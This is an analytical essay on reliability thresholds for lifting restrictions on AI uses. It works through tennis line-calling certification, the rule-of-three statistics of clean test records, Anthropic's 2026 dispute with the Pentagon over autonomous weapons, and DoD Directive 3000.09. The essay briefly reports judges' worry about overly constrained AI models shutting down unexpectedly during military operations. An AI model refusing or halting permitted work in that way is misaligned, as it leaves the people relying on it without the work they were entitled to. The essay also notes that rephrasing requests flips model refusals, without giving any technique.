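# Reliability thresholds as the condition for lifting restrictions on AI uses

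## Restrictions that depend on error rates, and what testing can prove

A reliability-based restriction limits the use of a system because of how often it now fails. If the system improves enough, the reason for the limit disappears. Other restrictions rest on principles of consent, accountability, or the dignity of the people affected, which better accuracy does not address. The AI company Anthropic gave a reason of each kind in February 2026. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), refused to supply models for fully autonomous weapons because current systems are "simply not reliable enough", and for mass domestic surveillance because that use is "incompatible with democratic values".

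Tennis has a more everyday restriction based on error rates. For most of the sport's history, people judged whether a ball had landed in or out. Many tournaments now use cameras instead, but only after testing has shown that a system makes few enough mistakes. According to The Star's *Tennis-ITF introduces tiered system to broaden access to Electronic Line Calling* (2025), the Australian Open, the US Open and Wimbledon had replaced their line judges by July 2025, while the French Open had not.

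Some restrictions rest on principle and do not depend on error rates. For example, if a polling firm could predict every citizen's vote with 99.99% accuracy, no democracy would let it fill in the ballots. A better forecast would not change this, because the purpose of a ballot is to let the voter choose.

If a restriction depends only on error rates, the objection behind it would disappear if the error rate fell to zero. Often part of the objection would remain. People object to software that sentences offenders because it makes mistakes, but also because they think an offender should face a judge who can give reasons and answer for them. If officials mention only the mistakes, a developer who fixes them will reasonably feel cheated when the ban stays. An official who objects on principle may also find "not yet" easier to say than "no", and then have no argument left once the error rate drops.

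### What a threshold has to state

Calling an AI system "not reliable enough" gives its developer no target. Engineers who write purchase contracts have long had to be more exact. Reliability Analytics' *Reliability Specification*, a summary that draws on a 1984 US military handbook, lists a numerical reliability requirement, a description of the environment, a measure of time, a clear definition of failure, and a test with criteria for accepting or rejecting the product. The buyer also has to decide who runs the test. A rule for lifting a restriction must cover all of this, as well as how much confidence the test must provide and what would bring the restriction back.

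Tennis has a nearly complete set of standards in the Electronic Line Calling Authorisation Body's *Electronic Line-Calling Systems* (2026), which sorts systems into Gold, Silver and Bronze classes. The table covers a Gold system that calls balls out in real time.

| What the threshold must state | The tennis rule |
| --- | --- |
| Kind of error | A bounce the system fails to detect, or a call that is clearly wrong |
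| Unit of exposure | Hours of operation |
| Maximum rate | One missed or incorrect call per 12 hours, over at least 120 hours |
| Confidence required | None attached to the rate |
| Operating conditions | Separate accuracy tests for hard, grass and clay courts; separate tests for indoor and outdoor use |
| Certifier | A joint committee of the International Tennis Federation, the men's and women's tours and the Grand Slam tournaments |
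| What brings the restriction back | Three unresolved "strikes" for failing the standards after approval |

Approval also comes in stages. A Gold system first runs in the background at a tournament while human officials make the calls, and then makes live calls with line umpires standing by. The lower classes have looser limits, with one error allowed in six hours for Silver and one in four hours for Bronze. Some conditions have nothing to do with errors. For instance, a system must not detract from spectators' enjoyment.

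*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) argues that an acceptable failure rate is a judgment about how much harm to accept in return for what the system offers, so no engineering calculation can supply it. Levy and Perl compare it to a speed limit, which reflects a tolerated number of accidents. They want a public authority, not the developer, to fix the rate in advance, along with the range of inputs it applies to. They say the EU's AI Act, the US government's AI risk framework and the Council of Europe's AI convention all call for safe systems, but none gives a figure for acceptable risk.

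### Which errors, and compared with whom

Average accuracy is a poor basis for a threshold because it counts every error the same. Suppose an emergency department sees 10,000 patients, 100 of whom are having heart attacks, and uses a program to decide who goes to the front of the queue. One program moves up all 100 heart attack patients, along with 100 people who have indigestion. A second program never moves anyone up. Each makes 100 errors in 10,000 decisions, so both are 99% accurate. But the second program's errors kill people, while the first's make other patients wait a little longer.

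A detection program can raise a false alarm, by reporting something that is not there, or miss something that is. Most such programs have a setting that reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so a program can meet a limit on misses alone by always sounding the alarm, or a limit on false alarms alone by never sounding it. A usable threshold therefore limits both error rates, and the two limits can differ greatly if the two errors cause very different amounts of harm.

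Tennis uses penalty points to weight line-calling faults by severity. An official logs the faults at each tournament, and the Electronic Line Calling Authorisation Body assigns 50 penalty points to a fault that gives a point to the wrong player and 10 to a clearly erroneous "out" call. A Gold system is allowed two penalty points per match, or 128 over 64 matches, so it can award two points to the wrong player but not three. This lets a vendor offset a grave fault by avoiding trivial ones, which seems acceptable in tennis. Where some errors are fatal, a separate cap on fatal errors is safer.

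The maximum rate can be an absolute threshold, a fixed number that doesn't depend on who did the job before, or a human benchmark, the failure rate of people doing the same task, which the system must match or beat. The tennis rules set an absolute limit of one error in 12 hours and a human benchmark for speed, requiring that the "out" call not come significantly later than a line umpire's would.

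The main argument for a human benchmark, and a strong one, is that an absolute limit can lead to more deaths. Suppose that people make a fatal error once in 10,000 cases, and a system makes one once in 100,000. Over a million cases, people would cause 100 deaths and the system 10. A regulator with an absolute limit of one in a million would keep the system out, and 90 more people would die.

A human benchmark is hard to define and measure, though. Evaluators have to measure people's failure rate on the same cases and with the same definition of failure as the system's, but people do not report all their mistakes. Evaluators also have to decide whether to compare the system with the average practitioner or a rested specialist. Even a system that beats people on average can do worse for some group that people served well. Careful measurement can at least reduce these problems. A deeper objection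 is that society may have tolerated the human failure rate only because it had no alternative, and matching people looks like a low bar once a machine can do much better.

### What a clean record proves

Whatever threshold a regulator picks, a test has to show that the system meets it. The hard case is a test in which nothing goes wrong. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) raised this problem with their fellow surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. Some surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths, or even no complications. After 100 operations without a complication, the risk may still be above zero, and surgeons need to know how high it could be.

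1. Let *p* be the chance that any one trial fails. The chance that it succeeds is 1 − *p*.
2. If the trials are independent, the chance that all *n* of them succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*.
3. The higher *p* is, the more surprising a clean record becomes. Find the *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance: (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Any higher rate would make the record more surprising still, so the tester rules those rates out. This value of *p* is the 95% upper confidence bound.
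4. Take logarithms: *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. So *np* is about 3, and *p* is about 3/*n*.

The surgeon with 100 clean operations can therefore claim only that the complication rate is below about 3%. Statisticians call this bound, 3/*n*, the rule of three. It is too loose for very small samples. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives the exact form for these, *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). With seven trials, the exact bound is 35%, while 3/*n* gives 43%.

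If one trial fails, the tester must add the chance of exactly one failure, and the equation becomes (1 − *p*)^*n* + *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1) = 0.05, which gives a *p* of about 4.7/*n*. Physicists who search for rare events use the same arithmetic, and the Particle Data Group's *Statistics* (2026) lists the multipliers as 3.00 for no events, 4.74 for one, and 6.30 for two.

| Failure rate to show, at 95% confidence | Trials needed if none fails | Trials needed if one fails |
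| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 470 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

At 100 trials a day, 300 trials take three days and 3 million take 82 years. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate of no more than one in a billion, the figure aviation uses for catastrophic failures per flight hour, would take roughly three billion runs without a failure. The paper also describes a partial solution. If a programmer can prove mathematically that the software works on most inputs, testers need to sample only the rest. If the unproved inputs make up a thousandth of real use, 3 million failure-free runs on them would give the same assurance as three billion runs on all inputs.

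Lax limits, by contrast, are cheap to meet. Carter and Woolson's example is cisplatin, a cancer drug that permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients at a certain dose. To show with 90% confidence that an added treatment brings the rate below 31%, researchers need only seven patients, provided that none of the seven loses any hearing. (They also warn against concluding from so few patients that a treatment is harmless.)

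Only trials in which the error could happen count towards *n*. To show that a triage program misses fewer than 1 in 100 heart attacks, a hospital needs about 300 patients with heart attacks. If 1 in 100 arrivals is having a heart attack, that requires about 30,000 arrivals.

Tennis attaches no confidence level to its error limit, so a system can pass without showing that its true error rate is within the limit. A real-time Gold system may make 10 errors in the minimum 120 hours, or one in 12 hours. By the same arithmetic, 10 errors show with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 17 per 120 hours, or one in seven hours. To show with that confidence that its rate is within the limit, the system could make no more than four errors. The gap is wider for a Gold review system, which rules on a single bounce after the point has ended. Its limit is one error in 120 hours, but even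 a flawless 120 hours shows only that the rate is below one in 40 hours. This hardly matters in tennis, where a wrong call doesn't endanger anyone, but the same omission in a rule about car brakes would be serious.

The bound 3/*n* is roughly the worst failure rate that the test record leaves open, not an estimate of the rate, and the true rate may be far lower. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance has drug-safety staff use the rule of three to label the frequency of some side effects found only after approval, which can make those effects look more common than they are. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) object more generally to using 95% bounds to be conservative. The practice can backfire when the bound is used in a later calculation, and they prefer to combine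 the test record with everything else that is known. That seems right for a doctor considering a treatment. But a certifier gets much of that other information from the company seeking approval, and the plain bound has the advantage of not depending on the company's opinion of its own product.

### How the bound can fail

The derivation assumed independent trials, but test trials are often correlated. Suppose a camera system passes 3,000 trials over 100 days, 30 a day, and whether it fails depends on the light that day. All the trials in a day then pass or fail together, so the test is closer to 100 independent trials. That gives a bound of about 3% instead of the 0.1% calculated from 3,000. Requiring varied tests helps a bit. Tennis requires at least two venues for a Gold system, to check that performance does not depend on the installation.

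Retesting similarly weakens the evidence that a pass provides. A system that fails once in 100 trials on average has about a 5% chance of completing a 300-trial test without a failure. Over 14 attempts, it is more likely than not to pass at least once. A certifier therefore needs to know about failed attempts or limit how often a vendor can try. The Electronic Line Calling Authorisation Body limits attempts by normally making a vendor whose system fails wait three months before applying again. The wait doubles with consecutive failures, up to a year.

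Some statistical methods also let testers watch as data comes in and stop when the results look good enough. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) constructs a bound that holds whenever the tester stops. It bounds the chance that the next session produces a kind of failure nobody has yet seen, which is narrower than the overall failure rate.

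The bound also holds only if the tests resemble real use. When they differ in a known way, testers can correct for the difference, but only for conditions they have tested. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes how to sort test cases into classes and re-weight each class by how often it is expected to occur in service. Say a vehicle system goes through 900 tests in daylight with no failures and 100 at night with two. The raw failure rate is 0.2%. If half of the real driving happens at night, the re-weighted rate is 1%.

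Small differences between test and use can matter a lot for language models. Levy and Perl cite experiments in which minor changes to the form of a harmful request flipped leading models between refusing and complying 5–20% of the time. An adversary makes the problem worse because he looks for inputs that fail, however rare they are in ordinary use. Levy and Perl's proposed certification method covers only natural variation, not deliberate attacks.

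Testers also have to notice the failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads "no serious adverse effects" in a drug trial to ask how many patients the researchers followed, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for such effects. If testers catch only half of all failures, a record with no observed failures supports a bound of 6/*n* instead of the usual 3/*n*.

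Finally, the system has to stay the same. Tennis vendors must give two weeks' notice before any change that might affect performance, such as new cameras or a major software revision, and the authorities can then repeat any of the tests. Levy and Perl likewise want a new certificate after every material update. Taken strictly, this resets the count of clean trials to zero each time. A developer can argue, often correctly, that a small change leaves most of the old record valid, but the certifier needs evidence other than the count to judge what the change affected. Unless some of the old record carries over, a product that needs 30,000 clean trials and gets a new version every month has to pass 1,000 trials a day to keep its approval.

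## Anthropic's refusal to supply models for fully autonomous weapons

Amodei's refusal came at the end of a contract negotiation. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), US intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. The terms for military users prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare.

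Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved, "may prove critical for our national defense". He objected only to using today's models in them, which he argued would put American troops and civilians at risk. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Department on research to make the models more reliable, and that the Department had not accepted.

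He defended the surveillance exception mainly on grounds of liberty. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Better accuracy would make this worse. (Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, which is a complaint about errors, but fixing that would leave the main objection in place.)

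### What would lift the restriction

Amodei gave the Department no way to tell when the weapons restriction would end. He did not specify the type of error to measure, the maximum error rate, the amount of testing required, or who would judge the results and when. He came closest to a benchmark when he said that autonomous weapons without proper oversight cannot be relied on to exercise the critical judgment that professional troops show every day. This suggests a comparison with soldiers, but he did not say on what task.

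A public letter written a day before an ultimatum expired is a poor place for an engineering specification, and Amodei had explained the proposed guardrails in more detail in a January 15 email. Levy and Perl would also say that a developer should not choose the reliability threshold. But Anthropic could have said which tests it wanted to see.

The New American's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance* reports that Anthropic argued in its lawsuit that it had never tested Claude for use in fully autonomous weapons. If it ran no trials, the upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 100%, so no failure rate can be ruled out. "Not reliable enough" may then mean only that nobody has shown Claude to be reliable enough. An untested model might need only the tests, without the further work that a failed test would require. Amodei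 did have general evidence about how Claude behaves, and he told the Department that the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes".

The tests would be hard to run. By the rule of three, showing that a weapon attacks the wrong target in fewer than 1 in 10,000 engagements would take about 30,000 engagements without such an error. No army can stage that many realistic engagements, so most would be simulated, and the simulations may not include the tricks a real enemy would use to fool the model.

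Even perfect reliability would not have lifted the restriction, because Amodei said autonomous weapons also need "proper oversight" and "proper guardrails, which don't exist today". He did not describe them. Oversight of a weapon with no human in the loop presumably means control before and after the attack, such as limits on where commanders may launch it, a way to call it off, and an investigation when it kills the wrong person. A developer cannot supply most of this by improving a model, so the Department would have to set it up and Anthropic would have to agree that it was good enough.

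The restriction also covered every fully autonomous weapon, regardless of operating conditions. Emil Michael, the Department's under secretary for research and engineering, objected to this, using the example of a Chinese hypersonic missile. The defenders might have 90 seconds to respond, and a human operator might be unable to tell by eye what to shoot at. Michael called an automatic counterattack low-risk because it would take place in space against an incoming missile.

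Michael's example is a good argument against a single threshold for all weapons. A false alarm in space might waste an interceptor, while a missed missile could destroy a city, so the limit on misses should be strict. For a drone hunting fighters in a crowded town, the limit on false alarms matters far more. The example is a weaker argument for using Claude, because warships have carried guns since the 1980s that can fire automatically at incoming missiles without needing a language model.

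### The Pentagon's position and the court cases

The Department held that the law, not a supplier, should limit how the military uses a tool. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to include "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on February 24 and, by Anthropic's undisputed account, called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Department.

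Officials also thought that exceptions would be unworkable in battle. "You can't lead tactical ops by exception," one told Semafor (*Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*). Michael later testified that in a December meeting Anthropic's leaders had said the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. If so, the only way to lift the restriction was to call the company, and no commander could plan around that. A published threshold would have served both sides better, since the Department could have checked in advance whether a weapon met it.

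Amodei accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but the two sides disagreed about whether a usage limit is such a decision. A helicopter maker that sets a maximum altitude isn't commanding the army, and most people would call the limit a fact about the helicopter. Anthropic described its weapons limit in much the same way. But the helicopter maker can support its limit with test data, and an army that flies higher in an emergency doesn't usually breach a contract.

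On February 27, after Anthropic refused the Department's terms, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth announced the same day that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and he barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The Department made the designation under two laws, so Anthropic brought two cases, and the courts reached opposite results.

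Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's actions in March and ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism, and that the designation did not fit a law Congress passed to deal with sabotage by adversaries. She struck down the designation, the government-wide ban and the order to contractors.

On September 25, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under a broader 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority held that a supplier can be a risk without any bad motive, and thought it enough that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version. The judges also accepted the concern, quoted from them in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*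 (2026), about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. A reliability test for a military model would have to count such shutdowns as failures, along with attacks on the wrong target.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted on November 20, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree. At the start of December 2026, of the two designations, only the one under the 2018 law still stood. Neither court had decided whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon.

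At the appeals hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas said that "the model is still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The judges offered this as a reason to let Hegseth exclude Anthropic, but it is also roughly Anthropic's reason for keeping Claude out of fully autonomous weapons. The same concern applies to competitors' models, since the government conceded in the San Francisco case that Anthropic's technology is no riskier to national security than any other black-box model. The government said Anthropic differed because the Department could not trust the company.

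### What the rival laboratories accepted

OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, announced its own deal for classified work within hours of the break. Under the part of the contract that OpenAI published, the Department may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. OpenAI also said it would run the models only in the cloud, not on the weapons themselves, and would keep its own safety software in place. In a memo to his staff, Amodei described this "safety layer" as "safety theater".

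OpenAI's restriction differs from Anthropic's in who can lift it. The Department writes its own policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, and can rewrite it. If the directive stopped requiring human control for some weapon, and no law or regulation required it, the contract's restriction would no longer apply to that weapon, however often the model failed. OpenAI could still object to running its models on the weapon, but it could not base that objection on the clause about human control.

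By March the Department had also brought Elon Musk's company xAI into its classified work and was trying to add Google. Fortune (2026) quotes Michael as wanting to give all the companies "the same exact terms because I need redundancy". Having several suppliers protects the Department if one withdraws, but it also means one supplier's refusal will do little to keep language models out of weapons if the others agree.

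### Who should judge

The case for trusting the vendor's judgment is that Anthropic's staff trained Claude and have seen it fail in ways that a buyer may not think to test for. Their warning also ran against the company's commercial interest. Anthropic had a two-year agreement with the Department worth up to $200 million, and it says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. A company's warning about its own product deserves more belief than its praise, though Anthropic also has a reputation for caution to protect.

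The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot see the Department's prompts, change or shut down a deployed model, or enforce its usage limits by technical means. Anthropic would therefore not learn of most failures. If it had wrongly agreed that Claude was ready for a weapon, it might have learned of the mistake from news reports. It could not do post-market monitoring, the collection of failures after approval so that the approval can be changed or withdrawn.

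The military knows the mission, what the targets look like, what the enemy will try, and how often its own soldiers make mistakes. Much of this information is secret. The military also has some experience with testing. Before a new Claude model enters operational use, the Department and outside cloud providers evaluate it on prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises these tests.

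The Department has mixed incentives, however. It wants weapons that work, and some failures kill its own troops. But others kill foreign civilians, who have no say in its decisions. A military that fears falling behind a rival also has a reason to accept a higher error rate than it would in calmer times. On the other side, AFPI, a conservative think tank that supported the government in court, argues that the people who set the terms of war should be those most accountable to the American public. That is a strong argument for letting accountable officials decide how much risk to accept, but a much weaker one for letting them measure it, since officials don't learn how often a model mistakes civilians for fighters by winning an election.

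A vendor could be required to report everything it knows about its model's failures but have no right to forbid a use, and the military could then decide using that evidence. The joint research that Amodei offered might have produced such evidence. But a military in a hurry could read the report and proceed anyway. An outside certifier with the necessary access and authority could stop it, if one existed.

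The designation may make vendors less likely to report honestly whether their models are ready. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. The majority would reply that the Department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, and that a vendor remains free to say its model isn't ready. That may be right legally, but an executive who has watched a competitor lose billions of dollars will probably hesitate to tell the Department that a product is unfit for a job the Department wants done.

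Some outside experts share Anthropic's technical judgment. Missy Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who studies automation at George Mason University, has argued that governments should prohibit generative AI from controlling any weapon because it is too unreliable. She does not oppose autonomous weapons in general. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she argued that people under pressure are poor at identifying targets, so having a person fire the weapon is a weaker safeguard than it seems. She would rely more on people certifying the weapon before it is used. On her view, Amodei was right about language models, but his restriction should not extend to simpler systems that have passed their tests.

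### Whether reliability is the real objection

Anthropic gave reasons besides reliability. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei called for "bright red lines" on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". The company also told the court that giving up its usage limits would contradict its "deeply held values". An army of reliable machines that never refuse an order could be more useful to a dictator than an unreliable one, so the worry about totalitarianism would grow as the error rate fell. The demand for oversight may have been meant to address this worry. If so, the Department had some reason to doubt that better test results would ever have been enough for Anthropic.

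Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, has made the best-known case for judging autonomous weapons by their performance. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he argued that machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers. A soldier who is unsure whether a figure in a doorway is armed may shoot to save his own life. A robot can wait, since nobody dies if it is hit. It also does not get frightened or want revenge for a dead friend. Arkin pointed to a US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. About a tenth admitted to mistreating them.

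Arkin's standard is human performance, and he has supported a moratorium until machines reach it. If he is right about what they can achieve, a permanent ban would lead to avoidable civilian deaths.

This benchmark would be especially hard to measure, because soldiers have reasons to hide unlawful killings. The average can also mislead, because copies of one program can all make the same mistake at the same time, whereas soldiers' mistakes differ somewhat from person to person. Arkin also had in mind a machine with a separate component, an "ethical governor", that checks each proposed attack against the laws of war and blocks unlawful ones. Claude's training to behave well is a much looser kind of control, so his argument lends little support to putting a current language model in charge of a weapon.

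The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks that good performance is not enough to justify using autonomous weapons. *Killer Robots* (2007) starts from the principle that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it. Suppose an autonomous weapon bombs soldiers who were trying to surrender. The programmers did not choose that target, and they may have warned that the weapon could make such choices. The commander sent the weapon out but did not pick the target either, and the more autonomous the weapon is, the less the commander's orders explain what it did. The machine cannot be held responsible, because nothing anyone does to it would count as punishment. Sparrow concludes that nobody can fairly be blamed, so using such a weapon is wrong.

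An obvious objection is that commanders already answer for weapons they do not fully control. An artillery officer who knows that one shell in fifty lands off target, and fires into a town anyway, is responsible for the people the stray shell kills. Sparrow answers that it would be unfair to treat a weapon that makes its own choices like a badly aimed gun. But for machines without that degree of independence, the objection seems largely right, and it gives reliability testing a second use. A commander who has a measured failure rate knows what risk he is taking and can answer for it. Without one, he can say with some justification that he had no idea the weapon would do that. Sparrow's argument is therefore strongest against an unpredictable model, and better testing would weaken it but not remove it.

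The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, has combined both kinds of objection. In 2021 it asked governments to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Better engineering and testing could take a weapon out of that category. It also asked them to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, partly because it considers it unethical for a machine to make life-and-death decisions about human beings. For the remaining weapons it proposed human supervision, the ability to switch the weapon off, and limits on conditions such as the type of target, the area and duration of use, and the presence of civilians. Under these rules, Michael's missile interceptor could be lawful if it were predictable enough and a human could intervene in time, but a drone that targets enemy soldiers would be illegal even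 if it never made a mistake.

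## How the Pentagon approves autonomous weapons

Anthropic's refusal determined only what one company would supply, and the Pentagon still decides for itself when an autonomous weapon is ready. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, sets out the procedure. The Department first issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that the directive prohibits neither developing nor using autonomous weapons, though news reports have often described it as a ban. Unless a weapon falls into an exempt class, senior officials must approve it before formal development and again before the military puts it into operational use.

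### Which weapons need approval

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if an operator can watch and override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only targets that an operator has selected. A missile that homes in on a particular formation of tanks chosen by an operator is semi-autonomous. A drone sent to destroy any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because the drone selects which tank to attack.

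Four kinds of weapon do not need senior approval:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to act autonomously;
- autonomous weapons that defend a base, or a ship or vehicle with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target only objects;
- autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed ships and vehicles, on the same two conditions;
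- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, as a radio jammer does.

Weapons exempt from senior approval still go through ordinary testing and legal review, and the Department must document why each one is exempt. A warship's automatic gun for shooting down incoming missiles qualifies for an exemption, but an autonomous weapon that targets people always needs senior approval. The Red Cross wants governments to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people.

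The line between autonomous and semi-autonomous depends on how the military intends to use a weapon, not on what the weapon can do. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes that the military fields some weapons as semi-autonomous although they could technically run without an operator. Only policy keeps a person in charge of them. The directive forbids commanders to use an exempt weapon outside its exemption without approval. But if the enemy jams the radio link during a battle, the operator can either lose the drone or let it choose its own targets, and perhaps nobody has tested how well it chooses.

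The directive also does not apply to software that isn't part of a weapon. It may not cover some of the programs that help staff officers find and rank targets, even if the officers approve whatever the programs suggest. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole "kill chain", from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The directive would then cover many of the jobs a language model is most likely to do.

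### Who signs, and when

Three officials must approve a weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest military officer. There is little to test at this stage, so they mostly examine designs and plans. They check that commanders will be able to exercise judgment over the use of force, that the weapon will stop or ask for instructions if it cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area, and that its design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. They also require a test plan and a preliminary legal review.

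Before the Pentagon fields the weapon, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering as one of the three signatories. The signatories must confirm that tests have assessed the weapon's reliability under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action. Operators must have clear ways to switch the weapon's functions on and off, and someone must be monitoring for changes in how and where troops use it. The Department must also have shown that it can reprogram the weapon quickly if it starts to behave in unintended ways.

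An approval covers only the weapon that the officials reviewed. A new version needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that it falls outside the original approval. For example, a drone approved to hunt warships on the open sea would probably need a new review before hunting them in a harbor full of fishing boats. The directive does not define "substantially". The military service that owns the weapon submits it for review, and a working group of officials advises on whether a review is needed, but only if asked, so a service in a hurry can decide on its own that its new software is a small change.

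After a weapon's initial operational tests, the Department must check that each later change, even a small one, has not degraded critical safety features, using automated tests and simulations where feasible. Testers also look for new operating states, such as "searching" or "attacking", and for changes in how the weapon moves between them. If those transitions change, testers may need to retest the whole system. This is a reasonable way to avoid resetting the count of clean trials to zero after every update when engineers can list the software's states. It works less well for neural networks, because retraining one can change which vehicles it mistakes for tanks without changing its list of states.

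In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The directive still requires the weapon to meet its separate requirements for testing and legal review. It does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver can last. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Department must now notify Congress of any waiver and report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

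### How reliable is reliable enough

The directive covers most of what a threshold has to state, but it gives no numbers.

| What the threshold must state | Directive 3000.09 |
| --- | --- |
| Kind of error | An "unintended engagement": force used against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage |
| Unit of exposure | None |
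| Maximum rate | "Acceptable levels" |
| Confidence required | "Sufficient confidence" |
| Operating conditions | Realistic ones, against adversaries who adapt |
| Certifier | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| What brings the restriction back | A substantial change to the weapon or its use; no set number of failures |

The directive carefully defines failure to include operator mistakes, jamming, decoys and hacking as well as broken parts, so a developer can't excuse a mistaken attack by blaming the user or the enemy. It defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission, which rules out a weapon that is safe only because it never fires.

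Suppose the Army runs 300 realistic trials of an autonomous drone, and it never attacks anything it shouldn't. By the rule of three, the drone's rate of unintended engagements could still be as high as 1%. An official might accept that rate for a drone that hunts warships in mid-ocean but reject it for one that will make 10,000 attacks in and around towns, where it would mean 100 attacks on the wrong people or buildings. The official could defend both decisions under the directive, but another official could also defend accepting the drone for use in towns.

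The requirement about adaptive adversaries makes the trials harder to interpret. Three hundred trials without a failure show how the drone copes with tricks the testers thought of, but the bound they set on its failure rate no longer applies once an enemy finds a new trick. Testers can ask a team to play the enemy and measure how long the team takes to fool the drone. This is worth doing, but nobody can convert the effort an attack takes into a failure rate without knowing how hard the real enemy will try.

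The directive mentions something close to numerical limits. The under secretary for research and engineering, currently Emil Michael, oversees the setting of research priorities, which are to include "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". The directive does not say when the thresholds are due or whether the Department will publish them, and does not require a weapon to meet them before officials sign. Michael's office also leaves the approval process once there are test results to compare with a threshold, although it keeps a seat on the working group that advises the signatories.

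Outsiders cannot work out the threshold from past decisions either. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023), a defense technology news site, that the Department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. In June 2026, the Department was still disclosing little about how it applied the directive (DefenseScoop, 2026). Senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons.

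The directive ties the standard of testing to the harm that an unintended engagement could cause. That harm differs greatly between weapons, which is a reason to set several thresholds, one for each class of weapon and setting, rather than a single number. Publishing the thresholds could help an enemy, because knowing how often a weapon mistakes a decoy for a target would show how many decoys to build. But the Department could fix the thresholds in advance, classify them, and show them to the congressional committees that oversee the military. Officials would then be unable to adjust the standard after seeing how a favored weapon performed. The Pentagon has set a numerical limit on a weapon's failures before, when it capped duds from cluster munitions at 1%.

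The directive's best-known requirement is equally open to interpretation. Designers must ensure that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over a weapon's use of force. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version specifies what level is appropriate or who decides. The US government says the flexibility is deliberate because the right level differs between weapons and situations.

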